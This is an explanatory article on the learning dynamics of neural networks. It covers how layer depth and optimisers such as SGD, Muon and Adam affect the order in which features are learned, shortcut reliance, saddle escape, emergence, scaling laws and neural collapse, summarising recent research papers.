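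The explanation is a version of stage-wise learning. A hidden direction that all the domains use receives error signals from every trained pairing, while a direction that serves one pairing receives them only from that pairing. Under gradient descent, the stronger combined signal makes the shared direction grow exponentially faster, and once it has removed the error, none is left to train the separate solutions. The spectral version gives every direction a step of the same size, so the shared direction grows no faster than the others. More training data from the same 14 pairings would not help, because the network already fits them.

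A second experiment used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 for steps of 2. The training data contained steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The SGD-trained model still learned to continue sequences with steps of −2 nearly as well as those with steps of 2. The Muon-trained model did badly on steps of −2.

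SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. It also disappeared when they added layer normalisation or the fully connected layers that transformers normally have, and when they shrank the attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions in the sequence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether language models would generalise better if developers trained them with SGD, which is in any case too unstable for training models of that size.

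There is better evidence that the order of learning matters in this task. When the researchers switched on the weights gradually, one head after another, a model trained with AdamW (a form of Adam with weight decay) learned the unseen step, though its success varied a lot with the learning rate. Presenting the steps in stages to the Muon-trained model did not help.

The staged schedule imitates what gradient descent does by itself in a simplified, linear form of attention. Each head multiplies three sets of weights, so while the weights are small and equal, they follow the same equation as a three-layer linear network, dz/dt = sz², and the heads grow one at a time. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that all the heads grow together under the spectral version of gradient descent.

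### When the strong feature is a shortcut

The earlier diagonal network with inputs of 1 and 0.5 shows how the same preference can help or hurt. Let the first input be a genuine feature that always equals the label (1 or −1), and the second a shortcut that equals k times the label during training. The table shows kc₂, the part of the trained model's prediction that comes from the shortcut. The end-to-end weights start at 0 in the shallow model, at 0.001 in the deeper models under gradient descent, and close to 0 under the spectral version.

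| Shortcut size k | Shallow | Two layers | Three layers | Two layers, spectral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 67% |

Under gradient descent, depth makes the model rely almost entirely on the stronger feature, whether that is the genuine feature or the shortcut. The spectral version divides the prediction more evenly between them. If the shortcut reverses its sign on new data and the label is 1, the two-layer model trained by gradient descent predicts 0.97 when the shortcut is weak (k = 0.5) and −0.96 when it is strong (k = 2). The spectral version predicts 0.33 and −0.33, so it is less accurate when the shortcut is weak and less wrong when it is strong.

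Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar reversal in a nonlinear network. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so both the position and the digit's shape predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network on these images, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

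With the pixel at its standard intensity, the model trained with SGD depended mostly on the digit's shape. The model trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and ended up depending on it more than on the shape. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either model, so the models differed in how heavily they used each feature.

The researchers then varied the pixel's intensity and recorded each model's best accuracy on ordinary digits. SGD did better at low intensities and Muon did better at high ones. A brighter pixel correlates more strongly with the label, as a larger k does in the example. The pattern was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, though here they measured accuracy on the images with a misleading pixel.

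This is good evidence that no optimiser is best for all shortcuts. The linear example explains why Muon gives a weak shortcut more weight than SGD does, but not why the pixel became the main feature. The accuracy comparison also takes each model at its best point in training. The researchers could find that point only because they had test images without the shortcut, so someone who did not know about the pixel would not know when to stop training.

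The result also qualifies earlier claims that SGD's preference for simple features is a handicap. Dragutinović and colleagues cite work by Vasudeva and colleagues in which 99% of the examples contained a dominant spurious feature and Muon learned the task fastest. They also cite a study by Shuche Wang and colleagues in which Muon did better than Adam at training a model to memorise biographical facts, some much more frequent than others. The rare facts gave weak signals but were true, so learning everything evenly helped.

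### Features that a network never learns

A shortcut can also stop a network from using other features at all. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with a data set called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph, a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other, so either half is enough to identify the class. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) recounts that their networks depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the predictions. Larger networks, standard regularisation, adversarial training and combining several networks did not solve the problem.

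Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) studied one cause, which they called gradient starvation. When a network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. With cross-entropy and two classes, the error signal is one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it falls from 0.5 when the network is undecided to 0.01 when it is 99% sure. If the digit alone makes the network 99% sure, the photograph's features receive a signal 50 times weaker than at the start. Starvation can occur in a shallow model too, but depth makes it more severe because the weaker feature has hardly grown by the time the error disappears, as in the linear example above.

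Yunis found a way to make networks learn the CIFAR photographs. He trained a small fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR until it converged, and took the three strongest singular directions on the input side of each weight matrix. He then trained a new network on the same data with those directions blocked, and repeated the process, blocking three more directions per matrix each round.

In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for 0 and 1. Exchanging the digits between the classes produced almost 100% error, while exchanging the photographs had almost no effect. In late rounds, exchanging the photographs raised the error above 60%. The training error was close to zero in every round, so the ordinary network had not used information that was sufficient to fit the data.

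This supports the idea that a network's strongest singular directions hold the features it learned first, and that those features keep it from learning others. Once the later networks could no longer use these directions, they learned the missing information from the images, not from the directions themselves. Blocking the directions also removes strong features whether or not they are spurious, and the networks' error on new MNIST-CIFAR images rose as they came to depend on the harder photographs.

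The method did not work on a larger problem. Yunis trained image classifiers on ImageNet and tested how useful their features were for CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs. Combining networks from successive rounds gave 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starts. He suspects that the later networks learned the same features again in a rearranged form.

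Muon alone did not make networks use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, although it enlarges the weaker directions of each update. Equal steps give a weak feature a larger share of the prediction, but not necessarily enough to change the predicted class. In the linear example with k = 2, two thirds of the spectral version's prediction still comes from the shortcut. Swapping the photographs tests only whether they change the predicted class, so it could miss a smaller contribution.

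### How batch noise changes Muon

The theory of equal growth assumes that the optimiser uses the exact gradient. In practice it uses an estimate from a batch of examples, and the noise in that estimate can partly restore the preference for strong modes. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) explain how in *From Parallel to Sequential*.

Suppose two modes have errors of 3 and 1. Without noise, the spectral version keeps only the sign of each error, so both modes take a step of 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added before taking the sign, the steps often go in the wrong direction, but they average 0.24 for the first mode and 0.08 for the second, close to the errors' 3:1 ratio. With a standard deviation of only 0.5, the averages are 1.00 and 0.95, so the modes still grow almost equally.

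When the noise is large, the average growth of a mode in an N-layer network is proportional to

c^(1−1/N) (s − c)

With large noise, the exponent for the spectral version is 1 − 1/N, half the 2 − 2/N under gradient descent. For two layers, c therefore appears as a square root, and the time to learn a mode from a start near zero is proportional to 1/√s. Strong modes are again learned first, but by a smaller margin than under gradient descent. In the plant example, when the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one is 100% learned under the noiseless spectral version, 22% learned under the spectral version with large noise, and 1.4% learned under gradient descent from a start of 0.001. With large noise, adding layers strengthens the ordering towards that of a two-layer network under gradient descent.

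Jacobs and Burkholz tested the effect on noise filtering with a diagonal network of depth 20 and a target that depended on only five inputs. They used sign descent, which is the same as the spectral version for diagonal layers. With exact gradients, the network fitted the training data but spread its weights over many irrelevant inputs, so the recovered weights had a large error. With small batches, or with noise added to the gradients, it found the five relevant inputs. Losing the order of learning can therefore reduce accuracy even when the data contain no shortcut.

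They also trained larger networks with Muon. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave weights of lower effective rank, and larger batches tended to reduce accuracy on new images. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they raised the learning rate in proportion. The theory predicts an increase, but one this small may have little practical importance.

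Lower rank is also only indirect evidence of better generalisation. It tends to accompany real structure in the data. Yunis found that networks trained on random labels had inner layers of higher rank than networks trained on correct ones. But a shortcut can also have low rank, as the two digit detectors in MNIST-CIFAR do.

Noise does not always restore the benefits of gradient descent. In the routing task, each batch contained only 14 examples, one for each trained pairing, and the spectral version still memorised them. Jacobs and Burkholz assume that noise is equally large in every direction, which is not true of real batches.

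Close to a solution, gradient noise usually outweighs the gradient. Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, shows that Muon's average update there is again a scaled gradient step. However, Muon also adds random variation, which momentum reduces but does not remove.

### Adam and other optimisers

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. This weakens the layer feedback, much as Muon does. Sign descent, a common simplification of Adam, follows exactly the same path as the spectral version in a diagonal network, so it also learns the modes together.

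The correspondence no longer holds with full weight matrices. Adam rescales individual weights, but a mode is usually spread over many weights, so Adam's updates can mix the modes even if the layers start aligned. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore have no exact solution for Adam and rely on experiments. In the MNIST task, Adam also did worse than SGD on ordinary digits when the pixel was faint. In the cycle task, neither Adam nor AdamW learned the unseen step without the staged schedule.

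*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) compares several optimisers in balanced, aligned linear networks of any depth. For each optimiser, a mode's growth rate is the product of two factors. The first, Nc^(1−1/N), comes from multiplying the layers together and is the same for every optimiser. The second is the speed of the individual weights, which the optimiser determines.

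Adam adds a small constant to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. If a mode's gradient is much smaller than this constant, Adam's step is proportional to the gradient, and the slow start of gradient descent returns. Shampoo, which rescales each update using all past gradients, also starts slowly, but weak modes later catch up. K-FAC, which corrects for an estimate of the loss's curvature, removes the slow start but still treats modes differently according to their targets. In practice, K-FAC includes a stabilising term called damping, which brings the slow start back for modes below a certain strength.

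Sabanayagam and Lucey also point out that an optimiser that grows weak modes faster does not necessarily keep modes that the data do not support. Suppose a mode starts with a strength of 0.01 but its target is zero. In a two-layer network under gradient descent, both weights shrink along with their product, so the decay slows and halving the mode takes 50 units of time. Under the spectral version, each weight falls from 0.1 to zero at a constant speed, and the mode disappears after 0.1 units. These results describe training on a fully known target. If noise is part of the training target, as when labels are wrong, the spectral version learns it quickly.

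### Updates between gradient descent and Muon

Because both extremes have drawbacks, an update between them might keep some of the preference for strong modes without the long plateaus. One way to get such an update is to change the number of Newton–Schulz iterations. *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank* (Long, 2026) analyses a version that first scales the gradient so that no singular value exceeds 1. Each iteration then changes a singular value x to 1.5x − 0.5x³, so small values grow by about half while values near 1 barely change. For example, four iterations change singular values of 0.9 and 0.1 to about 1.00 and 0.47, reducing their ratio from 9 to 2.1. With no iterations, the method follows the same path as gradient descent.

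Long studied a two-layer network that squares its hidden values, which is equivalent to a symmetric matrix factorisation. In an example with modes of strength 3, 2 and 1, training with up to three iterations approached the same first saddle as gradient descent, where the network has learned only the strongest mode. With four or more, training avoided that saddle. The training path can therefore change abruptly even though each iteration alters the update gradually. The threshold of four is specific to this example and its unequal starting weights. Every run reached nearly the lowest possible loss, so the experiment compares training paths and does not test generalisation.

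*Muonᵖ* (2026) raises the singular values to a fractional power instead of making them all equal. With a power of ½, values of 9 and 1 become 3 and 1. The step is still larger in the stronger direction, but by a smaller margin than under gradient descent.

Muon as people use it already falls partway between gradient descent and the exact polar update, because it runs only a few iterations. *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* (Shulgin, Laing and colleagues, 2026) shows that these iterations preserve the relative sizes of very small singular values, as gradient descent does. In a transformer trained with Muon, about a quarter of the singular values in the attention matrices were small enough for this to apply.

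## How much of this carries over to nonlinear networks?

Nonlinear networks also multiply layers together, so the size of one layer still affects how fast the others learn. But the exact results for linear networks also depend on two properties that nonlinear steps can destroy. The first is that gradient flow preserves the difference between adjacent layers, which stays nearly true while the weights are small. The second is that the data often split into modes that the network learns separately, which stays true only in some nonlinear networks.

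### Nearly balanced layers

The nonlinear step, or activation function, turns a hidden unit's input z into an output σ(z). In a linear network, enlarging either of two adjacent layers by 1% has the same effect on the loss, so gradient flow changes their squared sizes at the same speed. With an activation function between the layers, enlarging the upper one multiplies σ(z), while enlarging the lower one multiplies z. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, show that the gap between the squared sizes then changes at a rate set by the correction term

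zσ′(z) − σ(z)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The rate averages this term over units and examples, weighted by the error signal that each unit receives. The term is zero for a linear network. It is also zero for ReLU units, whose output doubles when a positive input doubles. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, it is about −⅔z³ near zero. At z = 0.1 the correction is only 0.7% of the size of tanh(z), but at z = 1 it is 45%.

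A network with one hidden unit predicts b·tanh(ax), where x is 1 or −1 and the target is x. If both weights are 0.1, a² grows at a rate of 0.0196 and b² at 0.0197. If both weights are 1, the rates are 0.20 and 0.36, so the balance between the weights soon disappears.

The identity holds for any smooth activation function and any differentiable loss. Rawal and DeWeese also prove a matrix version, which shows that the directions of adjacent layers stay nearly matched while the weights are small.

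### How long the first plateau lasts

Rawal and DeWeese use this approximate balance to calculate how long a deep nonlinear network stays near its starting saddle. Their network has one output and a smooth activation function that passes through the origin with a positive slope. The weights in the first r layers start at a small size ε, and the rest start at ordinary size. The network escapes the saddle when the weights in the first r layers reach a fixed threshold.

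While the output is close to zero, a typical small weight z grows at a rate proportional to Γz^(r−1), as in an r-layer linear network. Here Γ takes the place of the signal strength s and is the length of the vector E[yx], which lists the average product of the target with each input. The escape times therefore follow the same pattern as before, but depend on the number of small layers instead of the total depth. The table gives the times for a threshold of 0.1 when Γ and the product of the other layers are both 1.

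| Small layers r | Escape time, ε = 0.01 | Escape time, ε = 0.001 | Dependence on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | constant |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | log(1/ε) |
| 3 | 90 | 990 | 1/ε |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 | 1/ε² |

With r small layers, the time grows like ε^−(r−2) when r is 3 or more. A 20-layer network with two small layers has the same logarithmic delay as a two-layer linear network, because the other 18 layers change only the constant factor.

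The table uses a simplified chain of single weights, but Rawal and DeWeese proved the same dependence on ε for full networks. To test it, they used one measurement for each r to fix the unknown constant, then predicted the escape times at other starting sizes. The predictions were close for r from 1 to 6. They also held for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, including targets built from the real class labels, and under ordinary gradient descent with full or small batches. Most tests used tanh, but two other common activation functions, GELU and SiLU, gave nearly the same results with four small layers.

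The theorem has two conditions that can fail. One is that the network's initial output must correlate positively with the linear part of the target. Reversing the sign of the last layer reverses this correlation, so if the weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, at least half of all initializations fail the condition.

The target must also correlate linearly with the inputs to some degree. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and symmetric around zero, the target x₁x₂ correlates with neither, so Γ is zero. Any escape then depends on weaker, higher-order effects and happens on a different timescale.

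### Several features, one escape

Suppose the target is 3·tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), with whitened Gaussian inputs. The target contains two nonlinear features, but near the saddle the network is almost linear and has only one output, so it can respond only to the vector E[yx], which points along (3, 1). Rawal and DeWeese proved that the network's response grows along this direction. Its correlations with the two features therefore rise together in a ratio of about 3:1. The data, not the starting weights, determine this ratio.

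By contrast, in a two-layer linear network with separate modes of strength 3 and 1 that both start at 0.001, the weaker mode has reached only 0.0046 when the stronger one reaches 0.1. The ratio between them is then 22:1 and still growing.

The number of outputs explains this contrast better than the activation function does. A fully connected linear network with one output also has only one mode, no matter how many inputs affect that output. The networks in the earlier single-output examples learned in stages because they were diagonal, so each input had its own product of weights.

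Because the features contribute to a single vector, they can also cancel. Two contributions of length 1 at right angles have a combined length of 1.41, but at 170 degrees the combined length is 0.17, and escape takes eight times as long. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two features towards cancellation, the escape time rose as predicted. Across 18 test conditions, the vector length predicted escape times with an average error of 0.8%. Measures that added the features' strengths and ignored their direction were wrong by 38% to 49%.

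These results cover only the first escape. With whitened inputs, growth along this one direction can reduce the loss by no more than a linear model could. The network has to learn the remaining, nonlinear part of the target later, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether it learns that part in further stages.

### Stages in other architectures

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a more general account of learning in stages. It describes a layer as a sum of interchangeable units, which may be neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads. It defines a solution as simple if a network with few such units could produce it.

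A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one, for example by setting the weights of its surplus units to zero. If the narrow network has reached its best solution, its gradient is zero, and so is the gradient of the corresponding wide network. The wide network is usually at a saddle there, because its surplus units could still reduce the loss. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. Training can therefore move from a saddle that requires one unit to a saddle that requires two, with the wide network behaving like a narrow one between them.

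The network follows such a path only if one unit or direction grows well ahead of the others. In two-layer linear networks, differences in signal strength in the data cause one direction to grow ahead, and all the units contribute to each direction.

In networks where each unit's response is quadratic in its incoming weights, a small difference in starting weights can make one unit grow large well before another. Under a simple version of the growth law, dv/dt = v², if two units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second has reached only 0.083. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the second would have reached 0.9. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, belongs to this group when each head has separate key and query weights.

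The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because more random draws leave smaller gaps between starting values. Adding units to a linear network had little effect. Making all the signal strengths equal removed the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortened them in linear self-attention.

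Stage-wise learning can happen without a plateau at the start. A linear network that started with large, low-rank weights learned the first part of the task quickly and then went through plateaus. When the starting weights had as many directions as the task needed, the loss fell smoothly even though the network learned low-rank features, so a smooth loss curve does not prove that training is lazy.

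Tanh networks are an important exception. From a small start, their weights first approach rank one, as in a linear network. But once the units leave the nearly linear range, a tanh network with rank-one weights no longer behaves like a network with a single unit. Nothing then leads the network to the next saddle, and Zhang and colleagues think that tanh networks probably do not learn in stages in general. Their analysis of training covers only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, they offer simulations and a conjecture.

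*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a weaker tendency towards low rank in deep ReLU networks. In the best direction for leaving the first saddle, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which guarantees a factor of 2 only from the sixteenth layer onward. The paper also suggests that later saddles have increasing rank.

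### ReLU networks that train like linear ones

Some ReLU networks follow the linear equations much more closely. Theorists often omit biases, the adjustable constants that networks normally add to each unit's input. In *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?* (2024), Zhang, Saxe and Latham show that a two-layer ReLU network without biases can train exactly like a linear one. The data must contain x and −x equally often, and negating an input must negate its target. The weights must also have a particular form, which wide networks approach when their initial weights are small and random.

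In that form, a unit with output weight w has incoming weights wr, where r is a direction that all the units share. The unit responds only when r·x has the same sign as w, and it then contributes w²(r·x) to the output. When the positive and the negative output weights have equal sums of squares, the network computes a linear function. The symmetric data then give both groups of units the same signal, so the sums stay equal. Only half of the total squared weight is active for any input, so the network learns at half the speed of the linear one, and its weights are √2 times as large.

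This equivalence also limits what the network can learn. Suppose the target is x³ and the inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The network learns the best-fitting straight line, 3.4x, so it predicts 3.4 at x = 1, where the target is 1. More units would not help, because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and so a two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent only a linear function plus a function that takes the same value at x and −x.

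Agreement between linear theory and a ReLU experiment can therefore be weak evidence that the theory carries over to nonlinear networks, if the experiment used an architecture and data that made the ReLU network equivalent to a linear one. Zhang and colleagues point out that some theoretical work makes the data symmetric by adding a mirrored copy of every training example, which can stop the network from learning a task it might have learned without the copies.

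The exact equivalence fails in deeper networks. When the inputs are symmetric, the target is linear and the initial weights are small, the inner layers approach rank two instead of rank one, though the network can still learn a linear function.

The effect of biases is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suggested adding them to study genuinely nonlinear behaviour, but *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in which ReLU networks with biases learned much like linear models.

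### Sudden gains in ability

When a language model seems to gain an ability suddenly as its size, training data or training time increases, researchers call this emergence. The S-shaped growth curve of a two-layer linear model looks similar. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this curve could predict such jumps in a nonlinear network.

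They used parity tasks that Michaud and colleagues designed. A parity task asks whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Each input in the main experiments has 32 data bits and five control bits that indicate which of five tasks to perform. Each task, or skill, depends on its own three data bits. The skills' frequencies follow a power law, with the most common making up 59% of the examples, the second 20% and the fifth 4.5%. No single bit correlates with the answer, so Γ is zero and Rawal and DeWeese's escape law does not apply.

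The simplified model is a two-layer diagonal network whose inputs are the answers to the five tasks:

f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + … + a₅b₅g₅

The function g_k gives the correct answer, 1 or −1, when the input requires skill k, and 0 otherwise. The model only has to learn how strongly to use each answer. Each product a_kb_k follows the familiar S-shaped curve, at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency. If all the products start at the same size, the second skill takes three times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth takes 13 times as long.

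A real network has to find the relevant bits first, so it learns more slowly than the model. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues represented this delay by a single constant, fitted to a network trained on one skill, that slows the model 22-fold. With no further fitting, the model closely predicted when each of the five skills would appear in a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, and how quickly each skill would improve. They obtained similar results for a small transformer on the same tasks.

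They also predicted which skills appear as the amount of data or the width of the network increases, again after calibrating the model on the first skill. The original model can learn a skill from one example because it already has the answer as an input. To match the network, they replaced each answer with a set of functions that the model can combine correctly only after seeing a certain number of examples. The extended model therefore assumes the need for many examples rather than explaining it.

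The fit is good evidence that the network's learning curves have the same shape as the model's, but weaker evidence that layer feedback determines the order in which the network learns the skills. Each skill appears in different examples and is equally difficult, so if the skills do not interfere, a skill that is a third as common should take three times as long to learn under almost any gradient method. A shallow model with the same five answers as inputs would show the same ratio, but not the plateau before each jump.

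Supplying the answers also removes the hardest part of the problem, which is searching among the 4,960 ways to choose three bits out of 32. The constant reflects how much this search delays the network, but not how the network does it.

### From separate jumps to a smooth scaling law

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as a power of training time, data or size. Many separate jumps can add up to such a smooth curve. Suppose the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). By time T, the model has learned the skills with a frequency above roughly 1/T, which number about T^(1/(α+1)). The remaining skills account for a loss proportional to

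T^(−α/(α+1))

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues proved this law for their model and derived others. The loss falls with the same exponent in the amount of data as in training time. It falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of skills the model has room for. When the model's size and training time are chosen well, it falls as C^(−α/(α+2)), where C is the amount of computation. With α = 0.6, ten times the training time reduces the loss to 42% of its value, and ten times the computation reduces it to 59%.

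These exponents do not depend on layer feedback either. In a shallow model with the same inputs, a skill's error decays at a rate proportional to its frequency, and adding up the errors gives the same power of T. Watanabe and colleagues, by contrast, found that depth improved the exponent on hard tasks. In their setting, all the features shared one growth factor, while here each skill has its own.

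Nam, Fonseca and colleagues note that α between 0 and 1 gives small exponents like those in large experiments. The model is therefore compatible with the experiments, but measuring the frequencies first and then predicting the exponent would be a stricter test.

### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers trained for a long time end with very simple features in the layer before the output, a pattern called neural collapse. All the images in a class have nearly the same feature vector. Once the overall average is subtracted, the class vectors have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. In a classifier with ten classes, the features then occupy only nine or ten directions, even if the layer has hundreds of units.

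Nam and colleagues outline an explanation based on rank. Suppose a two-layer linear network starts with small weights and learns to match the labels exactly. With ten classes, the table of labels has rank ten, so the upper layer must also have rank ten. The conserved difference between the layers is close to zero, so the lower layer must have nearly the same rank and the same hidden directions. The features therefore lie in a ten-dimensional space, and the upper layer maps different vectors in that space to different outputs. Two images with the same label have the same output, so they must also have the same features.

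Getting right angles as well requires a further simplification, the unconstrained feature model, which treats each image's feature vector as a set of free parameters. The features then act as the lower layer. If training starts from tiny balanced weights and fits the labels exactly, the class vectors end up at right angles, and they have equal lengths if the classes are the same size.

Nam and colleagues call their derivation non-rigorous and cite other work for formal theorems. They expect the result to hold approximately in practical networks, which usually start with small weights and can fit the training data without needing every layer. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, and no linear function of those numbers fits all the labels, so the nonlinear layers have to make the classes separable before the argument can apply to the last layer. The argument explains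 why collapsed features are a natural end point once the lower layers can produce almost any features, but not how those layers become able to do so.

### The neural race

Networks often use the same hidden features for several tasks. In *The neural race reduction* (2022), Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen used gated linear networks to explain why. These networks contain several pathways, and fixed gates turn each one on for some inputs and off for others. Each active pathway is linear, but the network can compute nonlinear functions because different inputs use different pathways. The pathways race to remove the same error, and a pathway that is active for more of the data receives a stronger total signal.

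Suppose a network learns three equally common tasks, each of which requires multiplying the input by 1. It has one pathway shared by all three tasks and one private pathway for each. The shared pathway is trained on every example, and each private pathway on a third of them. If every pathway has two balanced layers and starts at 0.001, the shared pathway grows 990-fold, to 0.99, while each private pathway grows by the cube root of that factor, about 10-fold, to 0.01. If every pathway instead had one layer and started at zero, the shared pathway would end at 0.75 and each private one at 0.25.

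Depth thus turns a threefold advantage in data into almost complete reliance on the shared pathway, but only when the tasks agree. If two equally common tasks required multiplying by 1 and by −1, their signals to a shared pathway would cancel, and the network would learn the tasks through the private pathways instead.

The routing experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues support this account, since gradient descent found the shared solution and an optimiser without layer feedback did not. In both cases, though, the researchers chose which parts of the network each input used. An ordinary ReLU network also switches units on and off, but which units are on depends on weights that change during training. The race explains which of the available pathways wins, but not how a network forms useful pathways.

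### Should theorists solve linear models first?

Nam and colleagues want theorists to exhaust layered linear models before turning to nonlinear ones. This category includes models like the parity one, which are linear in each layer's weights but may use nonlinear functions of the input. Such models can show whether layered structure alone is enough to produce an effect. Nam and colleagues give grokking as an example. Researchers first linked it to the complexity of algorithmic data, but layered linear models later offered a simpler explanation.

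The opposing view is that these models leave out the main achievement of deep networks, building new features from old ones instead of only recombining them. *Nonlinear Advantage* applies the same reasoning to parts of ordinary networks. It gradually pushes individual channels towards linearity while trying to preserve performance, and notes that a fully linear channel only recombines existing channels. However, its subtitle suggests that trained networks may be less complex than people think, so the paper does not simply support the opposing view.

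Part of the disagreement is about what we can conclude from a successful linear model. If it reproduces a behaviour, nonlinear steps are not necessary for that behaviour, but a nonlinear network could still show it for another reason. Experiments that change the proposed cause are therefore more informative than similar-looking curves. Rawal and DeWeese do this by varying the number of small layers and the angle between features. The parity experiments are less informative because they mainly compare the shape and timing of the curves.

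Nam and colleagues suggest treating nonlinearity as a small correction to a solvable linear model, as physicists do with complicated systems. This works for layer balance, which is nearly conserved, but the correction stays small only while the units' inputs are small. The approach doesn't work for parity because the linear part of the target is zero, which leaves no linear solution to correct.

### Transformers and language models

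The direct evidence from transformers comes mostly from small models and artificial tasks. The parity experiment measured when a transformer learned each skill, and earlier experiments shortened grokking in one-layer transformers by changing the scale or balance of the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues confirmed their predictions about attention heads in linear self-attention, which leaves out softmax, the nonlinear step that sets how much weight each position gets in ordinary attention. Their results on saddles also cover attention with softmax, but their analysis of how training moves between saddles does not.

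Other findings are consistent with the theory but don't test it. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) describes a preference for simpler statistical structure early in training, which could arise from layer feedback or from stronger correlations in the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large transformers may learn more complex solutions by bringing additional layers into use. They also mention work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed up to half of the deeper layers of such networks and preserved their performance with a little further training. Removing layers after training shows that the model can do without them, but it doesn't show when the remaining layers became useful during training.

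The explanation of emergence is still an analogy for large language models. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues chose the parity tasks as a simple substitute for language, where even defining a skill is difficult. They also acknowledge the criticism that some apparent jumps depend on how researchers measure performance. For example, if a task requires ten correct steps and the success rate per step rises steadily from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. To apply the parity model to language, researchers would have to identify separate skills in text, measure how often each occurs, and predict when a model will learn each one.
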